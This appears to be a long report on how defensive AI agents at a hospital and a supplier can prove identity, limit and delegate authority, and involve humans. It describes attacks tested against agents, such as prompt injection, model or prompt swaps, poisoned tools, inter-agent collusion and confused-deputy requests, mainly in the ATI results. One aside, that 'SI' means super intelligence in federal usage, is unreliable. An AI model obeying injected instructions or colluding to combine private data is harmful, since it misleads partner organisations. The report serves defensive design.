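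**SPIFFE** (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) issues identities to running programs, called workloads. Its companion software, SPIRE, first checks the machine and the program, for example which packaged copy of the software the program started from. If these match an entry registered by the hospital's administrators, SPIRE gives the program an identity that typically lasts about an hour and renews automatically. The hospital and the supplier can exchange the public keys of their SPIFFE systems so that the supplier can verify that a registered hospital program sent the request. However, the hospital names its own SPIFFE domain, so the supplier has to confirm by another route, such as the contract, that the domain is the hospital's. SPIRE usually checks the program that surrounds the language model, so the identity may remain valid even if someone edits the agent's instructions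 in a separate file.

**OpenID Connect** lets employees log in to a partner's website through their own employer. When a hospital employee logs in to a supplier's website, the hospital's identity provider, which checks staff logins, signs a token that identifies the user, the service the token is for and when it expires. The supplier verifies the signature and never sees the password. The token proves that the hospital authenticated an account, but the supplier cannot tell whether the employee or an agent is using it. A draft extension, OpenID Connect for Agents, adds fields that identify the agent and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. According to Infosecurity Magazine, no such protocol for agents is in general use yet.

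A **verifiable credential** is a signed statement that its holder can carry from one organisation to another. The hospital could issue one stating that the agent belongs to its security team and may request isolation of the billing server. The agent presents the credential along with proof that it holds the matching private key. The supplier can check the hospital's signature without contacting the hospital, which helps if the attack has knocked out the hospital's login system. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST from a company that builds such credentials, argues that OpenID Connect and SPIFFE do not fully provide portable permissions, chains of delegation or offline checks. The signature proves that the hospital made the statement but not that the statement is true, so the supplier still has to decide whose statements to accept. If the supplier checks offline,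 it may also miss a recent revocation.

The **verifiable Legal Entity Identifier**, or vLEI, links these technical names to a legally registered organisation. It builds on the legal entity identifier, a code that banks and regulators use to identify the parties to financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees both. Approved issuers verify the organisation and the people who may represent it, and the resulting chain of signatures can extend to an agent. Biometric Update's *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* quotes the foundation's chief executive, Alexandre Kech, on the need to prove "which organization stands behind an agent and who authorized it to act". A vLEI would make it much harder for a fraudster to pass off a lookalike domain as the hospital, but it would not show whether anyone had tampered with the agent's software.

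Kech argues that controlling what each agent may do, under whose mandate and for how long, is "much more efficient than arming each agent with its own distinct identity". NIST wants every agent to have its own identity. NIST's position is more convincing for cyber defence, because if an attacker takes over one of the hospital's agents, the supplier needs to refuse that agent and keep accepting warnings from the others. The hospital could use both a vLEI to identify itself and a certificate or SPIFFE identity for each agent.

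Even together, these methods provide little information about the state of the agent using the key. Nguyen and Husain (2026) point out in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that nobody built them for a program that hands work to others and whose behaviour depends on its current model and instructions. Establishing the agent's state requires attestation, a signed report of the software, model and instructions it is running.

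### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with industry, proposed a project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would use commercially available products to demonstrate how existing standards, including OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, could work for agents. It would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track the data they use. It would produce a practice guide that organisations could follow.

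One of the three possible uses in the paper is security, where agents analyse security information and then recommend or take action for an organisation. The paper rates the risk as elevated because the data is sensitive. The hospital's agent fits this use well. But the initial project focuses on settings where an enterprise can see and control its agents, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore help the hospital manage its own agent more than it would help the supplier recognise an unfamiliar one. SpruceID asked NIST for a demonstration in which one agent uses systems belonging to many outside organisations.

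Booth and colleagues also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and published answers differ. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities bound to signatures of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. SpruceID prefers a long-lived identity with short-lived permissions. The supplier needs a lasting identity so that its written consent keeps referring to the same agent, and short-lived credentials so that a stolen one is useless once it expires.

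The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference talk notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post on shared logins and keys drew on those comments. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it serves and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

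A group within the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, reached a similar judgement in its reply to a separate NIST request about agent security. The group described a mismatch between the fine-grained control people expect and an identity infrastructure that is "still maturing" (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

The demonstration has not begun. Galluzzo's notice for his talk on 10 November still described it as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description as a future step. NCCoE is still accepting comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) A hospital that wants to connect its agent to a supplier's this winter will have no NIST practice guide to follow.

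### One request through Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, have built and tested Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), which combines identity with attestation and permission checks. ATI uses no new cryptography. It places a monitor in front of each organisation's agents, outside the language model, so that clever wording cannot change the monitor's decisions.

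Their tests used simulated universities rather than hospitals or security teams. In one example, an agent at the first university tells the second to mark a student, Sam Rivera, as graduated in the second university's own records. Beforehand, the two universities have exchanged the public keys of their certificate authorities and nothing else. In the design, the request then goes through five checks:

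1. Identity. The first university's agent signs the request with its private key. Its identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its public key, so another agent cannot simply claim it. The second university's monitor verifies the signature and refuses any request that has none.
2. Trust. The monitor examines the certificate attached to the request. A member of the federation must have issued it, and each member may vouch only for its own agents. The certificate must match the sender's key and still be in date, and the second university must not have revoked the first.
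3. Attestation. The monitor confirms that the second university's own agent, which is about to answer, runs the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions). It compares a hash of the prompt with a hash of the approved version, so changing a single word leads to a refusal.
4. Policy. The monitor checks each database read and write while the agent works. An outside request may read records but never change them. The monitor also refuses to process the same transaction twice and to release financial-aid records in bulk.
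5. Accountability. The monitor adds each permitted action to a signed audit log. This step blocks nothing, but it flags any request that reads private data from two or more offices.

In a recorded run without these checks, the second university's agent changed Rivera's record as instructed. With the checks on, the request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks, but the policy check blocked the change because the sender had no authority to alter that record.

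The same policy rule would stop the hospital's agent from having the billing server isolated, because isolation changes the supplier's system. For cyber defence, the supplier would need to replace the general ban with a rule that allows only what its written consent covers, such as one action on one named server during certain hours.

Nguyen and Husain also released ATI as a software package, in which attestation covers the sending agent. The sender's certificate authority records the approved model, tools and prompt hash in the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares this report with the token. The supplier could therefore refuse the hospital's agent if someone had swapped its model, even if its key and certificate were still valid. Nguyen and Husain examined several open-source tools in October 2026 and found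 no other that lets a receiving organisation do this.

A match proves only that the agent is still the one the hospital approved. The supplier sees only a hash of the prompt, so it has to trust the hospital's judgement that the instructions are sensible.

### How well the checks stopped attacks

The simulated federation had eight universities, each with five agents: one each for admissions, financial aid, the registrar and advising, and a liaison agent that dealt with outsiders. The attack tests used two of the eight universities. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attack cases and ran each three times for every combination of five wordings and five language models, or 75 trials per case. They began with no checks and added them one at a time. Five AI models judged whether each attack had been contained (stopped), and the majority decided.

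| Attack | Contained with no checks (%) | Contained with all blocking checks (%) | Check meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | Identity |
| Impersonator presents an unverifiable certificate | 53 | 100 | Trust |
| Compromised partner sends content with a hidden payload | 37 | 100 | Trust |
| Agent presents an expired certificate | 54 | 100 | Trust |
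| Certificate authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75 | 100 | Trust |
| Attacker swaps the agent's model | 0 | 100 | Attestation |
| Attacker replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79 | 100 | Attestation |
| Attacker alters the system prompt | 27 | 100 | Attestation |
| Attacker resubmits a completed transaction | 15 | 75 | Policy |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 71 | Policy |
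| Insider asks for a bulk export | 96 | 81 | Policy, in part |
| Attacker tells an agent to extract another office's data | 44 | 67 | None |
| Prompt injection in notes that the agent reads | 51 | 52 | None |
| Collusion that combines private data from two offices | 31 | 32 | None (the log flags it) |

Average containment rose from 43% to 49% with the identity check, then to 61% with trust, 76% with attestation and 84% with the policy check. For the expired certificate, the wrongly issued certificate and the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the step designed to stop the attack, and inferred the other values. The safer figure to quote is the rise from 40% to 80% on the 11 cases that they tested at every step.

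Both averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Eight of the 14 cases ended at 100%, and the system has a check designed to stop each of those eight. The same system would have averaged much lower on a list with more prompt injection and fewer bad certificates, so the 84% is not the chance that a real attacker would fail.

No trial without attestation caught the replaced model, because it did its job normally. The success of other attacks varied greatly between models. Two of the five models never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time, so a company that tested only one model could easily conclude that its system was safe. The choice of model made no difference where a check in code fully covered an attack.

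The policy rules helped less because they apply only if the agent acts in the expected way. The rule against repeated transactions relies on a transaction number, which some models left out. Results for cases that no check targeted changed by 10 to 25 points between steps, and Nguyen and Husain treat these changes as noise. The fall in the insider case and the rise in the case of the agent told to extract data are both within that range.

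The checks had little effect on ordinary work. Trials of six normal tasks succeeded 82 times out of 90 without the checks and 83 times out of 90 with them. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, far less than a language model needs to reply. If that held in a real deployment, the delay would not be a reason for a defensive agent to skip them.

### How far the results apply to defensive agents

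The simulation ran all eight universities in a single computer process, so no signature crossed a network, and there was no second organisation with its own administrators, settings or mistakes. It checked the sender's key and certificate once, where the request entered the federation. When the request passed from one university to another, the only entry check was whether the receiver had revoked its partner. The experiment therefore did not test the case that matters most to the hospital, in which the supplier independently verifies a certificate from outside.

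The simulation did not test attestation between organisations either. Its monitor compared the model, tools and prompt with stored values in its own process. The signed reports are part of the released package, which was not used to produce the results. The results support the idea that comparing an agent with its approved version catches changes, but they don't show how reliably two organisations could exchange signed reports.

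The study's tasks involved student records rather than network defence, and no request would have disconnected a server that other organisations needed. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of them small and released in 2024. Newer models may refuse more of the obvious attacks, which would raise the starting figure and shrink the improvement. They may also be better at finding ways around a policy rule. The identity and certificate checks should depend much less on the model, because they run before the request reaches it.

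Some of the scoring is uncertain. Four of the five judges were also models under test, so a model could grade its own work. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, which limits the influence of any one judge but does not rule out shared errors. In the runs with no checks or only the identity check, three models sometimes returned empty or rate-limited replies, and some of those trials may have received a score anyway. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, though these problems are unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 100%.

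Attestation has a more serious weakness in cyber defence, because the computer that runs an agent also produces the report about it. An attacker who controls that computer can make it report the approved model and prompt while it runs something else. Defensive agents work where attackers are trying to take over computers, so an owner cannot assume that the host is uncompromised. Special hardware could make reports harder to fake by measuring the software independently, but ATI does not yet use it.

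ATI cannot detect that someone has copied an agent's private key, so the hospital has to notice the theft, revoke the agent's identity and tell the supplier. An attacker who takes over the hospital's certificate authority could create new agents in the hospital's name, but not in the supplier's. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long recovery would take.

### What a verified identity leaves open

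Suppose the supplier receives a request to isolate its server and every check succeeds. The supplier can conclude that the sender holds a key that the hospital registered for this agent and, as far as the supplier knows, has not revoked. With attestation and an honest host, it can also conclude that the agent is running the version the hospital approved. It can therefore reject requests from unknown senders, and it knows which organisation to telephone if something looks wrong.

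The supplier still cannot tell from any of this whether the attack is real. The hospital's agent may have misread its logs or followed a prompt injection hidden in them. A prompt injection leaves the key, certificate, model and system prompt exactly as the hospital approved them, which is why containment of prompt injection stayed near 52% however many checks Nguyen and Husain added. Similarly, containment of collusion stayed near 32% because each agent read only data it was allowed to read and the combined request looked like normal work.

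Strong proof of identity could make such an error more damaging. The supplier would probably ignore an anonymous demand to disconnect its billing server but might obey one from a verified partner. If its agent obeys every verified request, anyone who can mislead the hospital's agent can shut down the server. Before its agent disconnects anything, the supplier should therefore ask for evidence it can check against its own records, such as the times of the suspicious logins.

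## How is an agent's authority limited and passed on to other agents?

With a verified identity, the supplier knows whose agent is asking for help, but not how much that agent may ask for. The hospital's agent may also start a helper agent during an attack and give it part of the work. Authority then passes from the head of security to her agent and on to the helper, and when the helper sends a request, the supplier has to work out how much of that authority it has. Limits on authority matter because a misled agent with a valid identity can do only as much damage as its permissions allow.

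The designs below come from research on AI agents in general and from draft standards, not from defensive agents at work between real organisations.

### What a grant of authority should record

In a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed what government services can check before they let an agent act. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she rated authentication of the person who approves an action as strong. She rated proof that someone may represent a company as weak, because it often rests on administrative records alone. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority remains "to be built". The hospital's supplier faces the same gap, although she was discussing public services.

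Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record. The right-hand column applies her list to the hospital.

| Field | Grant to the hospital's agent |
|---|---|
| Principal, whose authority it is | The hospital |
| Grantor | The head of security, by name |
| Actor | The hospital's agent, by its agent identity |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Ask a supplier to end sessions that use stolen hospital accounts, or to isolate a server that is attacking the hospital for up to four hours |
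| Individual or joint action | The agent may act alone for one server but needs the duty analyst's agreement for more |
| Validity and status | Valid until 31 March, currently active |
| Further delegation | Allowed to a helper agent, which may not pass it on |

The principal and the grantor are separate fields because the authority belongs to the hospital, and the head of security needs a mandate to pass any of it on. If she leaves, someone else has to take over the grant or withdraw it.

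*SentinelAgent* (2026), a research design for US federal agencies, uses similar fields and adds a statement of the task's purpose and a hash of the previous grant. The hash links the helper's grant to the one the head of security issued, so nobody can alter that original grant without breaking the link. Every chain must start with a human user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) expresses the right to delegate further as a number. Zero forbids it, one permits a single handover, and higher numbers permit longer chains. The hospital's agent would be set to one and the helper to zero.

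The supplier can check a grant by keeping its own record, by querying a register that the hospital maintains, or by accepting a signed credential. If the supplier keeps the record, the hospital has to report every change. A register stays current, but the supplier may not be able to reach it if the attack has disrupted the hospital's network. A signed credential works offline but may be out of date.

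### Calculating what the helper agent may request

Let H be the set of requests that the head of security allows the hospital's agent to make, P the set that this agent has passed on to its helper, and S the set that the supplier accepts from partners. The helper's effective authority E is the overlap of all three:

E = H ∩ P ∩ S

| Request | In H (hospital granted it) | In P (agent passed it on) | In S (supplier accepts it) | May the helper make it? |
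|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read login records on the billing server | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| End sessions that use stolen hospital accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolate the billing server | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Restart the billing server | No | Yes, by mistake | Yes | No |

The helper may make only one of these requests. In the last row, the hospital's agent has passed on a right it never had, perhaps because of a prompt injection. A supplier that checked only the helper's own grant would accept the request, so the supplier has to check the whole chain of grants.

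If the helper were allowed to pass a set of requests Q to another agent, that agent's authority would be E ∩ Q. Everything in this overlap is already in E, so a handover can narrow authority but cannot widen it. The same rule applies to limits, so if the hospital allows isolation for four hours and the supplier allows it for two, the limit is two hours.

Several designs enforce this rule in software. In *InterSAGE* (2026), narrowing an agent's authority requires only a set overlap and a signature check. *AgentCap* (2026) treats a request for wider authority as malformed, so the software rejects it without consulting a policy. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some systems let a language model choose the scope for a task. Cryptography can stop that scope from growing later but cannot correct it if it was too wide from the start.

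Checking that a request falls within overlapping permissions also does not limit how often those permissions are used. Suppose the supplier allows one isolation per night and the hospital's agent gives two helpers the right to request it. Both requests fall within the overlap, but only one can be allowed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing a scope offline cannot determine which helper may proceed. The supplier needs a shared counter that stays reachable during the attack.

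*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the safety of an action can also depend on what has already happened. Isolating the billing server may be harmless while its backup server is running, but isolating both stops all invoices. The supplier's agent therefore has to consider earlier actions as well as the current request.

### Authenticated delegation from a named person

The supplier can calculate the overlap only if the grants reach it in a form that it can verify. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to do this with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one service use a person's account on another within set limits, for example when an online calendar reads a traveller's flight bookings. Their design uses three tokens:

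- The user's ID token identifies the head of security, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies her agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for her. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It should also state how long it is valid and can set out the agent's scope.

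The supplier checks that the tokens belong together before it acts. It must trust the hospital's identity provider, which would confirm the identities of the head of security and her agent.

The head of security would probably find it easiest to write "isolate any supplier server that is attacking us". South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They suggest that a language model translate her sentence into exact rules for her to review and ordinary software to enforce. But she may overlook an error in a long list of rules, and a prompt injection could make the model write rules that allow too much. South and colleagues leave the question of how reliably models translate such instructions to future work. The hospital would do better to write and test its rules before an attack than to generate them during one.

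The proposal also covers agents in different organisations. One agent sends its limits in plain language, and the other replies with an exact interpretation, which the user or the sending agent approves. If the supplier has to enforce the limits on its own systems, the hospital depends on the supplier to do so correctly.

### Settled standards and current drafts

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an existing standard for a narrower part of this problem. It defines how a program can exchange one token for another that suits a particular service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has published it as a "Proposed Standard". Despite the name, the text has been through public review and represents the IETF's consensus.

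In an exchange, the hospital's agent sends a token for the party it represents, here the head of security, usually with another that identifies the agent itself. It can also name the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, may then return one with narrower permissions. The new token can express either delegation, which identifies both the head of security and the agent, or impersonation, which shows the supplier only the head of security. The hospital should ask for delegation, because with impersonation, as with a borrowed login, the supplier cannot tell that the agent is acting.

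An agent can also ask for more authority than it needs by combining requests. If it asks for one token to read logs from and isolate both the billing server and the mail server, it is asking for all four combinations of action and server. If it only needs to read the mail server's logs and isolate the billing server, it should request two separate tokens.

A token can list the chain of agents that have acted, but *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording this chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The token exchange standard allows a narrower token at each handover but does not require one. According to an IETF draft, the earlier agents in the chain are listed for information only, so the standard gives the supplier no rule for calculating the overlap in authority from them.

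Current drafts try to fill these gaps:

| Document | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* | Exchanges tokens and names who acts for whom | Published standard |
| Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Combines existing standards into recommended practice for agents | Draft of July 2026 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* | Records the limits set at each handover, not just the names | Draft of June 2026 |
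| Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* | Sets rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges | Draft of June 2026 |
| McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* | Describes delegated agents consistently across different kinds of token | Draft of April 2026 |
| Kumar (2026), in *DAAP* | Narrows delegated authority through token exchange | Draft of August 2026 |

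An IETF draft lapses after six months unless its writers renew it, and it has no official standing until the IETF approves it. The official record lists the draft by Liu and colleagues as an individual submission. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has contributors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, which suggests that large companies want a common approach. Its rule that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials is useful for defence, because a prompt injection then cannot make the model reveal them.

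In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no standard ready for everyday use that lets every service in a long chain trace the authority back to a person. The IETF's OAuth group took up the subject of agents that act for users that June, when several dozen individual drafts already dealt with parts of it, according to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). The principle of narrowing authority at each step is less settled than the number of drafts implies. A September review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), calls it a design intuition shared by a few early sources. The hospital and its supplier can use token exchange now, but they have to agree on their own way to record limits and may need to replace it later.

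### An agent with wide powers acts for a caller with few

The supplier's agent can isolate any of the supplier's servers because it has to defend all of them. Suppose the hospital's helper, which is allowed to ask only for certain sessions to be ended, asks it to isolate the payroll server. If the supplier's agent checks only its own permissions, which allow this, it will isolate the server.

Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider LLM-based agents especially susceptible because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction. In one variant, an agent that lacks a permission launches another agent to take the forbidden action.

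The remedy is to narrow authority at each handover and check it again at every sensitive action. The supplier's agent should judge a request by the caller's authority, which is the overlap E, not its own. The request therefore has to carry the caller's grants, and the supplier has to maintain rules for each partner. A mistake in those rules could block a genuine request during an attack. The rules can also let a bad request through, as happened in some of Nguyen and Husain's trials.

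### Authority changes after the check

In the example from Reid and colleagues, the buying agent checked its spending limit only once in several days of negotiation and exceeded it after it was lowered. A defensive agent can make the same mistake within minutes. Suppose it checks its authority at 1:50 a.m., and at 2:00 the head of security withdraws permission to isolate the billing server because other clinics now depend on that server. If the agent sends its isolation request at 2:10 without checking again, it uses authority it no longer has.

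Token exchange can prolong the problem. An exchange happens once and does not closely tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one. If the hospital withdraws its agent's token, the helper's token might still work.

The agent and the supplier should therefore check authority when the agent acts. *AgentCap* verifies the signature, limits and revocation status at every handover, without relying on earlier results. Reid and colleagues add that a change in permissions should interrupt agents already at work.

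These checks take time and depend on a connection to the current records. If the attack cuts that connection, the supplier must either refuse a request that may be genuine or accept one it cannot verify, and the two organisations should decide beforehand which the supplier will do. Short-lived tokens are a compromise. Jones and colleagues give the example of a one-minute token, which would limit how long a withdrawn permission keeps working but would require constant renewal.

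For purchases, Reid and colleagues also recommend a final confirmation and a cooling-off period, and they acknowledge that human review reduces speed and scale. A cooling-off period is unsuitable for isolating a server, because the attacker could keep working during the delay.

### Two organisations mean different things by "authorised"

Suppose the hospital's agent sends a request marked "authorised". The hospital uses this word to mean that the agent has a standing grant of authority, but the supplier uses it to mean that a manager has approved the particular action. The supplier's agent therefore skips its usual human approval and isolates the server. Nobody at the hospital has looked at the case, and neither agent reports an error.

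Two organisations can use the same label for different actions. If "isolate" means blocking internet traffic at the hospital but cutting every connection at the supplier, software that calculates the overlap between their permissions by comparing labels will include an action that the hospital never meant to grant. A common message format does not prevent this because, as Reid and colleagues explain, both organisations can fill in the same field correctly and still interpret it differently. Token exchange does not prevent it either, since each service defines its own permissions.

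The organisations need to define such terms in their agreement. Before either agent acts, the two agents should exchange a structured statement of the terms, such as "disconnect the billing server from all networks for 120 minutes, under a standing grant, with no human review". Reid and colleagues also recommend joint tests and a clause that settles whose interpretation applies in a dispute.

Staff at both organisations have to negotiate these definitions and update them when their systems change. A hospital with fifty suppliers might have to do this fifty times unless its industry adopts a shared vocabulary. The extra messages add little delay when software handles them, but much more if a person has to confirm the terms.

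### The case for detailed permissions and its main objection

With fine-grained permission, the agent needs specific authority for each action on each system. The main advantage is that ordinary software can still block an unauthorised action, such as isolating the payroll server, if an attacker tricks the language model into ordering it.

The main objection is that nobody can list in advance everything an incident will require. The attacker might move from the billing server to a file server that no grant mentions, and the hospital's agent would then have no authority to request its isolation. Booth and colleagues asked for advice on how to give an agent the least access it needs when its actions may be unpredictable. Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty in risk assessment, where assessors expect a full list of activities that nobody can write for a broadly capable agent. Organisations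 often respond by restricting the agent to narrow tasks, which makes approval easier but rules out some of the work they wanted the agent to do.

The hospital could require human approval for anything that its rules neither allow nor forbid. South and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them, and a tired analyst working at night would be likely to do this. South and colleagues prefer to restrict the systems and data an agent can reach, because these are easier to list than every possible task. Reid and colleagues suggest that people might approve an agent's plan instead of everything the agent could ever do, although someone would have to review the plan while the attack continued.

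The objection is strongest inside the hospital's own network, where the agent may have to investigate almost anything. It is weaker between organisations, because a partner rarely needs to do more than send a warning, ask for some sessions to end or request isolation. It is probably harder to predict which server will be involved than what kind of action it will need. The supplier can allow for this by naming a group of servers, such as all those that exchange data with the hospital, and keeping the list up to date.

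### Emergency powers agreed in advance

The two organisations could also agree on wider powers that apply only in an emergency. *Overlaying Governance* includes conditional delegation, in which an agent may use its authority only when specified conditions hold. Using this for defensive agents is a proposal, not a tested practice.

The hospital and supplier might agree that, during a declared incident, the hospital's agent may request the isolation of any server in the named group for 30 minutes. The agent could not pass this power on to a helper, and the supplier's contact person would receive an immediate alert. The agent still cannot widen its own authority, because H and S become larger only for a limited time and through the prior agreement of the people entitled to enlarge them.

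The most important choice is what triggers the wider powers. If the hospital's agent can declare an emergency by itself, an attacker who misleads it gains those powers. The supplier should therefore require something it can confirm independently, such as matching signs of the attack in its own logs or a declaration by its duty officer. The officer's declaration is harder to fake, but it may take several minutes.

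Emergency powers should also be limited to actions that the supplier can reverse quickly. Disconnecting a server for half an hour may qualify, but deleting files does not. Both organisations need to practise using the powers and review each use, or this convenient exception could gradually become the normal way to get requests approved.

Some attacks will fall outside even these powers, and the hospital's agent can then only defend its own systems and warn the supplier.

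## When must a human decide, and how can an owner stop an agent?

An agent can be fully authorised to act and still be wrong about the attack. The hospital must decide in advance whether its duty analyst should review the evidence before its agent asks the supplier to isolate the billing server at 2 a.m. It also needs a way to stop the agent if the analyst disagrees with its actions.

### Approval, supervision and fixed limits

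The hospital can involve its analysts in three ways. With prior approval, the agent proposes each action and waits for an analyst to confirm it. With supervision, the agent acts at once while an analyst watches and can halt or reverse its actions. With autonomy within fixed limits, the hospital decides beforehand which actions the agent may take, on which systems and for how long, and the agent must stop or ask when it reaches a limit.

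Approval gives the analyst the most control over each action, but it is slow. An agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, as Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in London and a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

Supervision does not slow the agent down, but the analyst has to notice a mistake in time. If the agent takes ten actions a minute, she has six seconds to judge each one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) warn in joint guidance that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Fixed limits need nobody's attention during an attack, but the hospital has to choose them well in advance,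 and they do not prevent mistakes within them.

Most owners will probably combine these methods. Lohn and colleagues suggested matching an agent's autonomy to the complexity of each action and the impact of an error, using levels like those for self-driving vehicles. Their report is now mainly of historical interest, because they found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use and focused on agents trained by reinforcement learning. But they observed that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval, so requiring an agent to ask first is not unusual.

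### Which responses need approval

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that owners classify an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. They also say the people who design or operate the agent, not the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. When an agent works across organisations, it also matters who bears the disruption if the agent is wrong. The table applies these criteria to the hospital.

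| Response | How easily someone can reverse it | Who bears the disruption | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the supplier | A correction can follow, but the data is already with the supplier | Analysts at the supplier, who lose time | Autonomy, with a cap on the number of alerts |
| Block an address at the hospital's firewall | Within seconds | The hospital and any legitimate users of that address | Autonomy, with a block that expires by itself |
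| Suspend a hospital account | Within minutes, once staff have checked with the user | The employee and perhaps her patients | Supervision, or approval for clinical staff on duty |
| Isolate the supplier's server | Reconnection may be quick, but the lost hours do not come back | The supplier and its other clients | The supplier's approval, unless both sides have agreed emergency conditions |
| Change code on a running system | Uncertain, because the effects may spread before anyone restores the old version | Everyone who uses the system | The system owner's approval, after a test |

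The same action can carry different risks. Suspending an office worker's account overnight may inconvenience nobody, whereas suspending the account of the only pharmacist on duty could delay medicines. The hospital therefore has to classify each action together with the people and systems it affects.

### Weighing a delay against a false alarm

For actions in the middle of the table, the choice depends on what a delay would cost. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss that waiting for a human review would allow if it is real, and D the cost of isolating the server during the review. Waiting costs pL on average. Acting at once costs D whether or not the attack is real. The agent should therefore isolate the server at once if

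pL > D

Suppose that L = $50,000 and D = $30,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Probability of a real attack (p) | Average loss from waiting (pL) | Cost of isolation (D) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $40,000 | $30,000 | Isolate at once and review afterwards |
| 0.3 | $15,000 | $30,000 | Wait for the review |

The two costs are equal when p = D/L, which is 0.6 here. The agent should act if p is above that value and wait if it is below.

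The rule gives the right answer only if whoever applies it counts everyone's losses. Suppose the hospital bears L and the supplier bears all of D. A hospital that counts only its own losses would compare pL with zero, so it would ask for isolation however unlikely the attack was. At p = 0.3, isolation would save the hospital $15,000 on average and cost the supplier $30,000. If the hospital bore a share s of D, it would ask for isolation whenever p exceeded sD/L.

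| Share of D that the hospital bears | Probability above which the hospital would act |
|---|---|
| All | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.3 |
| One tenth | 0.06 |
| None | 0 |

Giving the decision to the supplier creates the opposite problem. If the supplier bears D and none of L, it would refuse even at p = 0.8, saving itself $30,000 but costing the hospital $40,000 on average. The two organisations therefore need to agree in advance on a threshold that counts both their losses and those of the other clinics that use the server.

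L should include only the loss that remains after the hospital has taken cheaper measures. If the hospital reduces L from $50,000 to $20,000 by locking its own accounts and blocking the server at its firewall, isolation is no longer worth $30,000, even if the attack is certain. Losses to the supplier's other clients could change that result, because the hospital's firewall does not protect them.

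The value of p is the least reliable part of the calculation. An agent may report a probability of 0.8 for alerts that are real only half the time. At a true probability of 0.5, waiting costs $25,000 on average, so an agent that acted on its own estimate would make the wrong choice. An attacker can also raise p by faking evidence. The hospital should compare the agent's past estimates with what its analysts later found, and adjust the threshold if those estimates tend to be too high.

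A faster review reduces the harm from either mistake. If L and D both grow in proportion to the length of the review, halving the review time halves them both but leaves the threshold at 0.6. Paying an analyst to be on call within ten minutes may therefore do more good than refining the formula. Harm to patients is hard to include in the formula, so the hospital should keep a list of actions that could endanger them and always require approval for those actions.

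### How much speed does defence need?

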